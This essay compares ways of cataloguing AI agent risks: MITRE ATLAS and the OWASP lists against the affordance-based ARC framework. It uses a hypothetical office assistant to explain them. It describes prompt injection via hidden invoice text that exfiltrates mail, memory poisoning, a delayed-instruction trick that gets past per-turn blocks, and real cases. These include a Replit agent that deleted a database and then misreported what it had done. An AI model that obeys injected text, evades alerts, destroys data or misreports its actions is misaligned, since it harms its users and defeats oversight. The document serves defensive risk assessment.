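# Organizing AI agent risk by affordances or by attack types

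## AI agents, what they can reach, and two ways to list their risks

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and takes actions over several steps, using tools. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. When an agent produces text, other software acts on it directly, such as by sending a message, running a program or editing a file. A mistake can do damage before anyone reads the text, so an organization that runs agents needs a list of what could go wrong.

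People sort lists of agent risks either by the attacks someone might make or by what the agent, or the model inside it, can do. In an attack list, the main entries are threats or attack techniques (methods an adversary uses to get a result). MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, and the lists from OWASP, a software security foundation, are attack lists. In an affordance list, the main entries are actions the agent can take, such as sending email or running code. The Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, which Singapore's government technology agency developed with a university, is mostly an affordance list. Developers of the most advanced models also sort by ability, but they mean the model's skill. Their dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model is good enough at something like hacking to cause or enable severe harm. An organization can use any of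 these to fill in its risk register, a table of identified risks with their ratings and controls.

### How an agent acts on the world

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which introduced the ARC framework, divides a single agent into four components. The central component is a large language model, which reads and generates text. Instructions set the agent's role and limits, memory carries information from one step or job to the next, and tools connect the model to files, databases and web services.

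The parts work in a loop. Software around the model gives it the instructions, the task and a description of each tool. The model responds with a request, such as to search a mailbox for the word "invoice". The software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then reads the updated text and makes its next request, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it. The model can act only through these requests, so what it can do depends on which tools the software connects and which accounts those tools log in with. An email tool poses more risk when it logs in with the chief executive's account than with an intern's.

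Suppose a company sets up an office assistant of this sort. It reads a shared mailbox, searches the web, sends email from a company address, runs code on a work server, and keeps its own notes between jobs. An employee asks it to collect the month's supplier invoices, convert them to one currency and send the total to the finance team. The assistant searches the mailbox, opens eleven attachments, looks up exchange rates on the web, writes and runs a short script to add up the figures, and sends an email. Nobody approves the individual steps, because the company wanted an assistant that could do the job without that supervision.

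Suppose one of the invoices has an extra line, in white type on a white background, with an instruction to forward every confidential message to an outside address. This is prompt injection, which means putting text where a model will read it in order to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. It can work because the employee's request and the supplier's invoice both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell instructions from material it is only supposed to process. The attacker doesn't need a password and can email the shared mailbox or put the text on a web page that the assistant is likely to visit. Khoo and colleagues gave this risk the highest likelihood score, 5 out of 5, for a hypothetical research agent that searches the web, because real cases exist and the attacker needs no access to the system.

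### One assistant, two lists

A security team that starts from attacks might write down these risks for the office assistant:

- Prompt injection, through an email, an attachment or a web page.
- Memory poisoning, where an attacker gets a false note into the assistant's file and the assistant relies on it in later jobs.
- Impersonation of an employee whose requests the assistant carries out.
- Theft of the login that the assistant uses on the server.
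- A tampered tool, for example a mail connector from a supplier whose systems an attacker has broken into.

A team that starts from affordances would go through the things the assistant can do:

- Reading the mailbox can expose salaries, contracts and password-reset links.
- Searching the web brings in text that strangers wrote, and the search terms can carry private information out.
- Sending email can disclose documents, or commit the company to something in its own name.
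- Running code can delete files, tie up the server or reach other machines on the network.

The two lists overlap a good deal. The invoice with the white type, for example, belongs under prompt injection in the attack list and under both reading and sending in the affordance list. But a strict attack list leaves out accidents, because they involve no attacker. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to tidy a project folder, and the assistant misjudges which files are duplicates and runs a script that deletes the only copy of a contract. The affordance list covers this deletion under running code, whether the cause is a bad guess, a hidden instruction or a stolen login. However, that entry is too general to show a tester how to hide an instruction in an invoice.

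### Access, authorization, skill and inclination

An affordance is a way of acting on the world that an agent's tools, accounts and surroundings make possible. A permission is authorization to use an affordance, often with limits. Model capability is what a model has the skill to do when given suitable tools and prompting, and propensity is how likely a model is to do something it can do.

Affordances do not match tools one to one. Khoo and colleagues point out that several competing search products let an agent do the same thing, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub lets it do many things, from committing code to reading other people's proposed changes.

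In the office assistant, the four things can easily differ. If company policy lets the assistant write only to colleagues but its email tool accepts any address, then writing to outsiders is an affordance it has no permission to use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describe a similar case, an AI system that can reach a social media site and read posts but may not publish any. They also describe the reverse, a system that has permission to publish but no access to the site. Such a permission has no effect until somebody, such as the IT department, connects the missing tool, which may happen months after the policy was written.

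How well a limit protects the company depends on how it is imposed. If "write only to colleagues" is a sentence in the assistant's instructions, the limit holds only as long as the model follows it, and prompt injection is an attempt to make the model stop. If the mail server rejects outside addresses, no wording in an invoice can get a message through to them, so outside email is effectively no longer an affordance. People describe both measures as restricting the agent's permissions, even though they offer very different protection.

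Skill is also a separate matter. Suppose the work server has an unpatched flaw that a well-made program could use to take over the machine. The assistant can run code there, but its model is not good enough at hacking to find the flaw. The company then switches to a newer model that can find it. The tools, accounts and policies stay the same, and every line of the affordance list is still correct, but the assistant could now take over the server.

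The remaining factor is propensity, or what a model tends to do with the access and skill it has. A model with the access and skill to mail the client list to a competitor ordinarily won't do it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, illustrates the idea with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. It usually refused requests for harmful content politely, but people could "jailbreak" it with prompts that got past the refusals, which showed that it had the ability all along. Prompt injection is similar in that the attacker adds no skill and need not add access, and tries only to change how the model uses what it already has.

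### Capability in principle, now and within reach

A model can often do much less now than it could in an ideal setting. Sharkey and colleagues, also writing at Apollo Research, therefore distinguish three kinds of capabilities. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from its present position. Contextual capabilities are thus a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities.

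For example, a trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but it has neither the contextual nor the reachable capability until someone loads it. A model that knows how to browse the web lacks the contextual capability to do so without an internet connection. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it has a browser, it can find a calculator online, so adding them is a reachable capability.

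On this account, new affordances enlarge the other two sets without changing a system's absolute capabilities. Training on a fixed body of text does nearly the opposite. The model's absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, but during training it can only output predictions for the current batch of data. Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent, and argue that the amount of auditing should rise with either. One of their main recommendations is to audit any proposal to change a system's affordances.

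The office assistant's reachable capabilities are probably the ones to worry about, and they are the hardest to write down. The company gave the assistant no access to the payroll database, but the assistant reads a mailbox that receives password-reset links and runs code on a server where other users may have left passwords in files. In a few steps, it could use the affordances on the company's list to gain others that nobody listed. A list with one row for each tool the company provided would cover only the contextual capabilities.

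A model's capability depends partly on what surrounds it. Sharkey and colleagues prefer to speak of AI systems, which include the model, its standing prompts, the software that chains its outputs together and any databases it consults. A model without hacking skills may acquire some if its prompt contains the manual for a piece of attack software. The results of a capability test therefore also depend on how hard the testers try. Stix and colleagues define capability as what a system can do when people elicit its abilities optimally and give it sufficient resources, and they warn that performance in realistic conditions may be very different.

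### The same words for different things

The word "affordance" has no settled use. It comes from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, and Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, applied it to the design of computer interfaces. Gaver defines affordances as properties of the world that make an action possible for an organism equipped to act in certain ways. A cat door, for example, affords passage to a cat but not to a person. Affordances exist whether or not anybody perceives them, so a pit hidden under brush still affords falling. Gaver calls an affordance hidden when no information about it is available, and false when appearances suggest one that does not exist, as when the handle on a locked door suggests that pulling will open it.

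Gaver was writing about people using door handles and scrollbars, but two of his ideas also apply well to AI agents. The reset links in the shared mailbox gave the office assistant a way into other accounts from its first day, whether or not anyone at the company had noticed, so from the company's point of view they were something like a hidden affordance. Gaver also describes sequential affordances, where acting on one reveals the next. A person grasps a door handle, feels that it turns, turns it and finds that the door will open. An agent could explore a server in much the same way.

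Khoo and colleagues cite Gaver but define their terms differently. They call the actions an agent can carry out on its own "capabilities", and keep "affordances" for the surrounding features that enable those actions, namely the agent's components and the design of the system. The language model is one of those components, so it counts as an affordance too. Their capabilities include planning, which depends largely on skill, as well as running code and making payments, which depend largely on access. They describe the framework as "capability-centric", but most of its capability entries are affordances in the sense defined earlier.

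Stix and colleagues use the earlier Apollo paper's definition of affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system. This is close to the ordinary meaning, the actions open to an agent. Frontier developers use "capability" to mean the model's skill. For example, Stix and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic threshold that a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Three facts about the office assistant show how much these vocabularies differ.

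| Fact about the assistant | Khoo and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a working email tool and can send messages | Capability (interaction) | Affordance, through which it exercises a capability | Contextual capability, which an available affordance makes possible |
| An access rule confines it to internal addresses | Access control, part of the system's design | Limited permission | Guardrail, which narrows the available affordances |
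| Its model plans a ten-step job well | Capability (cognitive) | Capability | Absolute capability |

This confusion matters in practice because "the agent's capabilities have increased" may mean that someone installed a better model or that someone connected another tool. The sensible response to a new model is to test the agent's skills again, while the sensible response to a new tool is to ask whether the agent needs that access at all.

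### Why the sorting key matters

The choice between two lists can affect which risks people find, because they search entry by entry and easily miss whatever has no entry. The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes assessments that start from threats, from assets and the impacts on them, or from vulnerabilities. All three involve the same factors and activities in a different order, but NIST warns that the starting point can bias the results and cause assessors to overlook some risks. It advises them to look again from a second direction.

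An example from the manual shows how this might happen. A server can go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods it with traffic, or because of a malicious administrator, an administrator's honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. A team that lists only attacks would find the first two causes. A team that starts with "the server goes offline" would have a fair chance of finding all five. NIST counts accidents and breakdowns as threats, so a list that starts from threats can include them too, though whether it does depends on who writes the entries.

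Psychologists have studied a related habit with fault trees, which organize things that could go wrong into functional categories (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*). A tree for a car that will not start might have branches for the battery, the fuel, the ignition and "all other problems". If someone removes the fuel branch, the probability of fuel trouble ought to move to "all other problems", but people move too little of it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a study of experts and laymen, calls this pruning bias. In its first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust completely.

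This evidence is only indirect, because judging how likely the branches of a ready-made tree are is a different task from listing agent risks. Still, it suggests that an "other" row in a risk register is weak protection against missed risks, even when experts fill in the register.

### Attackers first or the system first

Security engineers had to choose a starting point long before AI agents existed. Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system's security might fail, and Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* distinguishes versions that centre on assets, on attackers and on the software itself. Attacker-centred work sometimes involves estimating an adversary's resources, abilities and motives, which is hard for a company whose software runs in many places because its customers may face quite different enemies. Attackers also adapt to defences, for example by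 waiting, choosing an easier target or changing their method. NIST calls this "threat shifting".

Microsoft had advised its engineers to "think like an attacker", but Shostack found that the advice meant nothing to many of them and that they were reluctant to admit it. He suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to understand how those engineers felt.

In the method he describes, engineers first draw a diagram of the system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, and mark the trust boundaries, where the two sides have different privileges. A typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements. The engineers then check each element against the kinds of threat that tend to affect its type, using a list called STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For a log file, for instance,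 they consider whether an attacker could delete the records. Even experts had doubts about the completeness and repeatability of brainstorming, whereas engineers with only a modest knowledge of security could follow this procedure. Microsoft's training page *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* still offers an attacker-focused approach alongside a system-focused one.

The system-first method has always relied partly on attack lists, though. Its table of which threats to look for at which elements came from an analysis of previously reported security flaws, and Shostack doesn't claim that it applies everywhere. Similarly, a team going through the office assistant tool by tool lists "running code" because the company installed that tool, but the team can list only the harms it has heard of or imagined.

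## Lists of attacks: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE and OWASP collect and publish other people's experience of attacks, which a team can use when it reviews its own system tool by tool. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of about a hundred techniques, grouped by the attacker's goal. Each OWASP list contains the ten problems that its contributors think developers and security teams should deal with first.

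### The structure of ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both are grids in which each column lists the techniques for one tactic, meaning an aim the adversary has at some stage of an attack. Some techniques have sub-techniques. For example, AI Agent Context Poisoning has one for an agent's long-term memory and one for a single conversation thread.

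The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. An intruder might look for information about the target (Reconnaissance), get in (Initial Access), keep access after a restart or password change (Persistence), gain higher permissions (Privilege Escalation), steal data (Exfiltration) and disrupt or destroy things (Impact). *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training site CyberDefenders, says that 14 of the 16 come from ATT&CK. MITRE added AI Model Access because someone who holds a model's weights can attack it in more ways than someone who can only send it queries. It also added AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practise on.

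MITRE's data file doesn't include totals. CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also gives 16 tactics and 170 techniques. These counts go out of date quickly because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies.

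MITRE links each mitigation, or defensive measure, to the techniques it works against. A case study breaks one attack into steps and matches the steps to techniques. A technique can appear under more than one tactic. For example, PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists AI Agent Tool Invocation under both Execution and Privilege Escalation, because an attacker who gets an agent to call its tools may want to run code or gain higher privileges.

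Every tactic in ATLAS is an adversary's, so the list has no natural place for the office assistant that deletes the only copy of a contract by mistake. The nearest technique is Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, which MITRE defines as something an adversary does.

### One technique from entry to mitigation

ATLAS has an entry for almost exactly what happens when the office assistant obeys the invoice with the white text. It is called Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) and is listed under the Exfiltration tactic. MITRE describes an attacker who exploits a tool that can write, such as one that sends email, edits documents or updates customer records. Confidential information goes into the tool's inputs, and the tool sends it to an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls, which may look like ordinary work to anyone watching.

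The tool may be legitimate, in which case the attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent misuse it. The tool may also be malicious itself, which MITRE lists as a separate technique, AI Agent Tool Poisoning. A poisoned tool can change the inputs and destination of a legitimate tool that the user is using normally.

The earlier steps of the invoice attack have their own entries. White text on a white background is an example of LLM Prompt Obfuscation. Getting the text into a mailbox that an agent reads is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, and the instruction itself is LLM Prompt Injection. Splitting the attack into steps helps a defender, who may only need to stop one of them. Either a filter that strips out hidden text or a mail server that rejects outside addresses would stop this attack.

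PromptRiskDB links AML.T0086 to the mitigation AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (AML.M0028), which says that a tool should inherit the access limits of the user or agent that calls it. If an intern asks the office assistant to collect invoices, the mail tool would then open only messages the intern may read. This reduces what an attacker can steal, but anything the intern may read can still leave the company. Other mitigations in ATLAS could help with that. Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) include checking a tool call before it runs and requiring human approval for actions that outsiders can see. AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) records an agent's intermediate steps, including the data and tools it uses.

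The entry starts from an attacker's aim, but its advice is about the agent's access. To follow that advice, a team needs its own inventory of which tools can write. The team should define "write" broadly enough to include the office assistant's web search, because search terms can leak information.

ATLAS includes a case study of a very similar system. PromptRiskDB's record of it, *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, describes how researchers from the security company Zenity used prompt injection to extract an organization's data through a customer service agent that monitored an email inbox. The record has 14 steps and mentions 12 techniques. The attack was an exercise on an agent that Zenity built itself and modelled on one made by the consulting firm McKinsey, although CyberDefenders describes the case studies in ATLAS as real attacks on real systems. The case shows that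 the attack can work on a realistic design, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used it.

### Maturity labels

In September 2025, MITRE introduced a maturity label for each technique to show such differences. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorized mock attack) or another demonstration on a realistic system. Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

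In the July 2026 data, AML.T0086 and data destruction through an agent's tools are both Realized. Poisoning an agent's memory is Demonstrated, and poisoning the data sources that an agent's tools use is only Feasible.

The maturity labels measure evidence, not difficulty or damage. MITRE rates attackers' use of journals and conference proceedings as Feasible, the lowest grade, although anybody can read a conference paper. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, present a new filter that lets users sort the grid by maturity. The filter helps teams decide what to fix first, but a team that showed only Realized techniques would miss memory poisoning.

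### Agent tools in the names of attacks

ATLAS's vocabulary has moved some way towards affordances. The same September 2025 update renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The old name suggests that someone has broken into a plugin. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, the attacker uses access to an agent to call the agent's existing tools, including tools that ordinary users can't reach directly. Later additions include AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, where the attacker uses an agent's connections to document stores, email or chat to search for passwords.

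Another of the 2025 additions, Discover AI Agent Configuration, covers attackers who find out what an agent is connected to, for example by reading its configuration files or asking it what tools it has. MITRE notes that this can reveal "exfiltration paths like the ability to send emails". The attacker is in effect listing the agent's affordances, and may end up knowing more about the agent than the company that runs it, if the company has never made such a list itself.

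### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In December 2025, OWASP released its list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario). It credits hundreds of contributors and presents its ten entries as a response to incidents. It names an incident for most of the entries.

The entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10 after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, describe different kinds of things. An entry can name a cause (the act or fault that starts the trouble), a route (the path the trouble takes through the system), a weakness (a flaw in the design or set-up that lets it happen) or a consequence (something the agent ends up doing or suffering). OWASP does not use these four labels, but a reader can assign them using the definitions in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

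| Entry | What happens | Mainly names a |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text from an attacker turns the agent towards the attacker's objectives | Consequence |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Route |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent holds or inherits more authority than it should | Weakness |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent trusts outside tools, prompts or agents that nobody has verified | Weakness |
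| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Consequence |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information that the agent relies on later | Cause |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking the sender or the contents | Weakness |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | Consequence |
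| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent made it look safe | Route |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Cause or consequence |

Some of these labels are debatable, but it would be hard to justify giving all ten entries the same one. Goal hijack, for instance, is an effect of prompt injection, which has no entry of its own in this list. The standard example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot. In the variant that Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, and the victim later asks Copilot to summarize the thread. Copilot follows the instruction and sends earlier emails and attachments to an outsider, without the victim clicking on anything.

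"Unexpected code execution" is also named for a result. In the example, the experimental agent Auto-GPT visits a web page containing instructions to download and run a script. It follows them, and the attacker's commands then break out of the container (a sealed-off environment for running software) and reach the machine underneath. This attack also began with text that the agent should have treated as data.

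The weaknesses exist whether or not anyone exploits them. In the example of identity and privilege abuse, a programming assistant with a powerful GitHub login token leaks it to a less trusted agent when handing over a task. An attacker who could never have obtained the token then sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public. For insecure communication between agents, Sotiropoulos imagines an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied description, so that other agents send it their messages. In the supply-chain example, a GitHub connector's output suggests further actions, and the agent mistakes them for part of its job and carries them out with its own credentials.

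Memory poisoning is the OWASP entry with the closest match in ATLAS, which has a sub-technique for it. Sotiropoulos's example is an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text affects the assistant's answers weeks later. Human-agent trust exploitation can be a later stage of a memory poisoning attack. For example, a poisoned memory leads an assistant to report that a fraudulent supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and a finance employee with the authority to pay approves it.

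A cascade can start without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent that watches a network mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, and other agents respond by isolating systems and shutting down services. The first mistake could be a hallucination or a false alert that somebody injected. The explanation of the mechanism on the cascading failures slide has nearly the same wording as the one on the memory poisoning slide. This is probably a copying mistake, although memory poisoning is one way to start a cascade.

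Rogue Agents is the hardest entry to place. If an attacker has compromised the agent, going rogue is a consequence of the attack. But in the named incident, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database in 2025 and then misreported what it had done. No attacker was involved, so the agent's own behaviour was the cause. This entry and Cascading Failures also cover accidents, while the rest of the list covers only attacks.

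Mixing the four makes the list approachable for readers with different jobs. A tester can turn "memory poisoning" into a test more easily than "cascading failures", because poisoning memory is something a tester can do to the system. An engineer will probably get more from "insecure inter-agent communication", which is something to repair. The mixture also means that the ten entries are not ten separate risks.

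### Excessive agency and least agency

OWASP's older Top 10 for LLM Applications, last revised for 2025, also mixes different kinds of entries. Prompt Injection is a technique, Improper Output Handling is a weakness, and Misinformation is a consequence that needs no attacker. Excessive Agency (LLM06) concerns what a system can do, and its three forms are too much functionality, permission and autonomy.

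The office assistant could easily have all three. Its functionality is excessive if the mail connector can also delete messages and set up forwarding rules, which none of the assistant's jobs require. Its permission is excessive if the connector logs in with an administrator's account that can open every mailbox in the company. Its autonomy is excessive if it can write to customers and suppliers without anyone's approval. The company can find these problems before anybody attacks, without knowing how an attack would work. Excessive Agency is therefore an affordance entry inside an attack list. But it is a very broad entry, because it puts the forwarding rules, the administrator's account and everything else the assistant can do but shouldn't under a single heading.

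Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that OWASP had already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper into the security of agents. The newer list has no entry called "excessive agency", but it covers parts of the idea under Tool Misuse and under Identity and Privilege Abuse. In the same list, OWASP promotes a general principle, "least agency", which extends the old security rule of least privilege. Under least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Under least agency, an agent also gets only as much freedom to decide and act as its task requires, and an organization avoids using an agent where a simpler program would do.

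EchoLeak suggests why least privilege alone may not be enough. Copilot leaked the data using the victim's own permissions, which may have been appropriate for the victim. The problem was that Copilot could use them on a stranger's instructions. Sotiropoulos recommends combining "agent-aware" least privilege with content checks, monitoring and separation of duties. The more general recommendations are narrow tool scopes, sandboxes and approval of individual actions. For the monthly invoices, least agency might mean having an ordinary script add up the figures and an employee press "send".

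### One event under several entries

OWASP's entries name different parts of the same chain of events, so one incident usually falls under several. Goal hijack (ASI01) covers the point when the office assistant starts to follow the instruction in white type on the invoice, and tool misuse (ASI02) covers the point when it forwards the messages. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) also applies if the assistant's account can open mail that the employee who gave it the job cannot. Memory poisoning (ASI06) applies if the invoice also causes the assistant to save a note for later jobs.

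OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, version 2.01, quantifies this overlap by mapping prompt injection to six of the ten categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

The exact figure depends on what counts as crafted or injected input. Such input appears in Sotiropoulos's slides for all ten entries if a forged message between agents and a false security alert both qualify. Either way, a company that scored the ten entries separately and added up the results would count the same attack many times. The overlap is also useful, because a single measure, such as blocking mail to outside addresses, can reduce the risk under several entries at once.

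OWASP also files real incidents under several entries. Its round-up for 1 January to 11 April 2026, which Claw Times summarizes, covers eight incidents and maps each to both Top 10 lists. They include a supply-chain breach involving the AI software package LiteLLM and indirect prompt injection against the AI features of the monitoring product Grafana. In another, an agent running in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, deleted the contents of a user's inbox. Claw Times mentions no attacker and presents the deletion as an example of excessive autonomy.

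The largest breach for which Claw Times gives a figure exposed about 150 gigabytes of Mexican tax and voter data. Attackers used Anthropic's model Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against government agencies. OWASP filed the breach under Excessive Agency (LLM06), Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) and Tool Misuse (ASI02).

Only the disclosure entry fits the case well. Excessive Agency and Tool Misuse are mainly about an organization's own agent doing harm that the organization didn't want. Here the AI worked for the attackers and did roughly what they wanted. Cutting the permissions of every agent the Mexican agencies ran would not have limited the attackers' own tools. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary network attacks, seems to fit the case better. Version 20 includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among its new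 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

### How security teams use attack lists

Despite this untidiness, attack lists give security teams several things they would struggle to produce alone, the simplest being a shared set of names. If a tester reports AML.T0086, the engineers, the auditors and an outside supplier can all look up the same description. MITRE also links many ATLAS entries to their ATT&CK equivalents, so a team that already watches for attackers searching a network for stored passwords can see that the ATLAS entry Unsecured Credentials is the same problem. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, now covers ATLAS as well as ATT&CK in its search and cross-referencing, according to MITRE's *D3FEND Resources*.

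Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. This is the consultancy's impression from practice, and it does not compare teams that use ATLAS with teams that don't. Thoughtworks rates ATLAS "Assess", which means the framework is worth exploring but is not yet recommended for adoption.

Techniques are also specific enough to turn into detection rules. CyberDefenders advises teams to compare the logs they keep with the techniques in ATLAS, and warns that most will find that nobody checks an AI model's prompts and tool calls. A team could use AML.T0086 to set an alert for whenever the office assistant reads a message from outside the company and then sends an email to an outside address.

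With another ATLAS technique, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, an attacker could get round a careless version of that rule. The attacker hides text instructing the model to wait for a later event, such as the user's next request. Some agents block certain tools during any turn in which they have read untrusted text, so delaying the instructions gets past the block. An alert that checked only the current turn could miss the theft for the same reason. A team could learn from the entry "can send email" in an affordance list that email needs guarding, but not that an attack might be delayed.

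Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks that red teams can use to imitate attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organization's chatbots. The supporting code lets testers swap in different models, so an organization can repeat the same test after it changes its model. MITRE plans to connect the code to Caldera, its tool for automating mock attacks.

Links to real cases help teams decide which attacks to address first. MITRE now writes rapid-response reports on major incidents, and MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques to find "chokepoints" that attackers rely on. A case study based on an exercise can also be a good starting point for testing if its target is similar enough. A tester at the office assistant's company could take Zenity's case study, email a harmless version of the hidden instruction to the shared mailbox, and continue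 through the 14 steps until something stopped the attack.

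## Lists of affordances: the ARC framework and rules on combined access

Testers can work directly from a catalogue of attacks, but many people who build agents have no security training. Khoo and colleagues consider threat modelling, including OWASP's work on agents, highly complex for these developers. They designed the ARC framework for a central team that oversees all of an organization's agents. Developers fill in simple forms about the agents they build. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, Singapore's national framework for AI agents refers readers to ARC for sample controls.

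### How ARC turns actions into a risk register

A team using ARC first describes its system under three headings. Components are the model, instructions, memory and tools. Design covers how several agents work together, what each may access, and how well people can monitor and trace their behaviour. Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own, of which Khoo and colleagues list 13. Every agent has components and a design, so the risks under those headings set a minimum standard for all agents. Agents differ mostly in their capabilities.

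The table shows how many risks the draft register attaches to each capability, and which capabilities the office assistant has.

| Capability | Group | Risks in the draft register | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and goal management | Cognitive | 2 | Yes |
| Delegating to other agents | Cognitive | 2 | No |
| Choosing tools | Cognitive | 1 | Yes |
| Natural language communication | Interaction | 6, shared with the next row | Yes |
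| Images, audio and video | Interaction | The same 6 | No |
| Official communication | Interaction | 2 | Yes |
| Business transactions | Interaction | 2 | No |
| Internet and search access | Interaction | 2 | Yes |
| Computer use (mouse and keyboard) | Interaction | 2 | No |
| Other programmatic interfaces | Interaction | 1 | No, if its connectors are standard |
| Code execution | Operational | 2 | Yes |
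| File and data management | Operational | 4 | Yes |
| System management | Operational | 2 | No |

Some of these assignments are debatable. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a guide on the framework's website, counts sending emails autonomously as official communication. The paper's definition covers only messages that formally represent an organization to outsiders. An assistant that could email only the finance team would probably have this capability under the guide's definition but not under the paper's.

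The team then considers how each element could fail. Agent failure covers poor performance, unreliability and misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what people intended). In external manipulation, somebody attacks or tricks the agent. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent relies on breaks, proves inadequate or comes under an attacker's control. For the office assistant's file management, examples might be a wrong guess about which files are duplicates, a hidden instruction to delete a folder, and a connector that deletes files it should archive.

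Each failure has to lead to at least one of nine hazards. The four security hazards are damage to data, to applications, to infrastructure and networks, and to identity and access controls. The five safety hazards are illegal activity, hateful or discriminatory content, other inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation.

A finished entry combines an element, a failure mode and a hazard. In one of Khoo and colleagues' examples, an agent overwhelms a database with inefficient queries. The element is file and data management, the failure mode is agent failure, and the hazards are to applications and infrastructure. Some combinations make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions, so teams have to use their judgement.

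The draft register contains 46 risks: 11 from components, 7 from design and 28 from capabilities. The office assistant's seven capabilities bring 19 risks. Its team would start with these and the 18 from components and design, 37 in all, including a few about groups of agents that it could dismiss at once. The entry on prompt injection through malicious files or data covers the invoice with the white text, and the entry on unintended overwriting or deletion of files covers the lost contract. Both are listed under file and data management, so the accident, which has no natural place in ATLAS, is handled the same way as the attack.

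Next, the team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Impact depends on the setting. For example, a hallucination may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in a legal document. Likelihood depends on factors such as how easily an attacker could repeat a known attack and how much access the attack requires. The organization sets a minimum for each score, which Khoo and colleagues call the relevance threshold. Only risks that reach both minimums require specific controls.

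The draft register suggests 88 controls at three levels. Organizations must adopt Level 0 controls unchanged and should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, while Level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems. For example, the controls against accidental deletion include versioning that makes files recoverable (Level 0), no write access unless strictly necessary (Level 1) and human approval for destructive changes (Level 1).

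Khoo and colleagues criticize threat-modelling frameworks for relying heavily on human oversight, but many of their own controls rely on it too. One Level 0 control is to review all code that an agent writes before running it. If a person has to review the code, the office assistant becomes much less useful for the monthly invoices.

### The case for sorting by action

Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for building the framework around capabilities. One is that actions make a better unit than tools, because separate rules for each new connector would soon become obsolete, inconsistent and too restrictive. If the office assistant's company changes its search provider, for example, the entry for internet access can stay the same.

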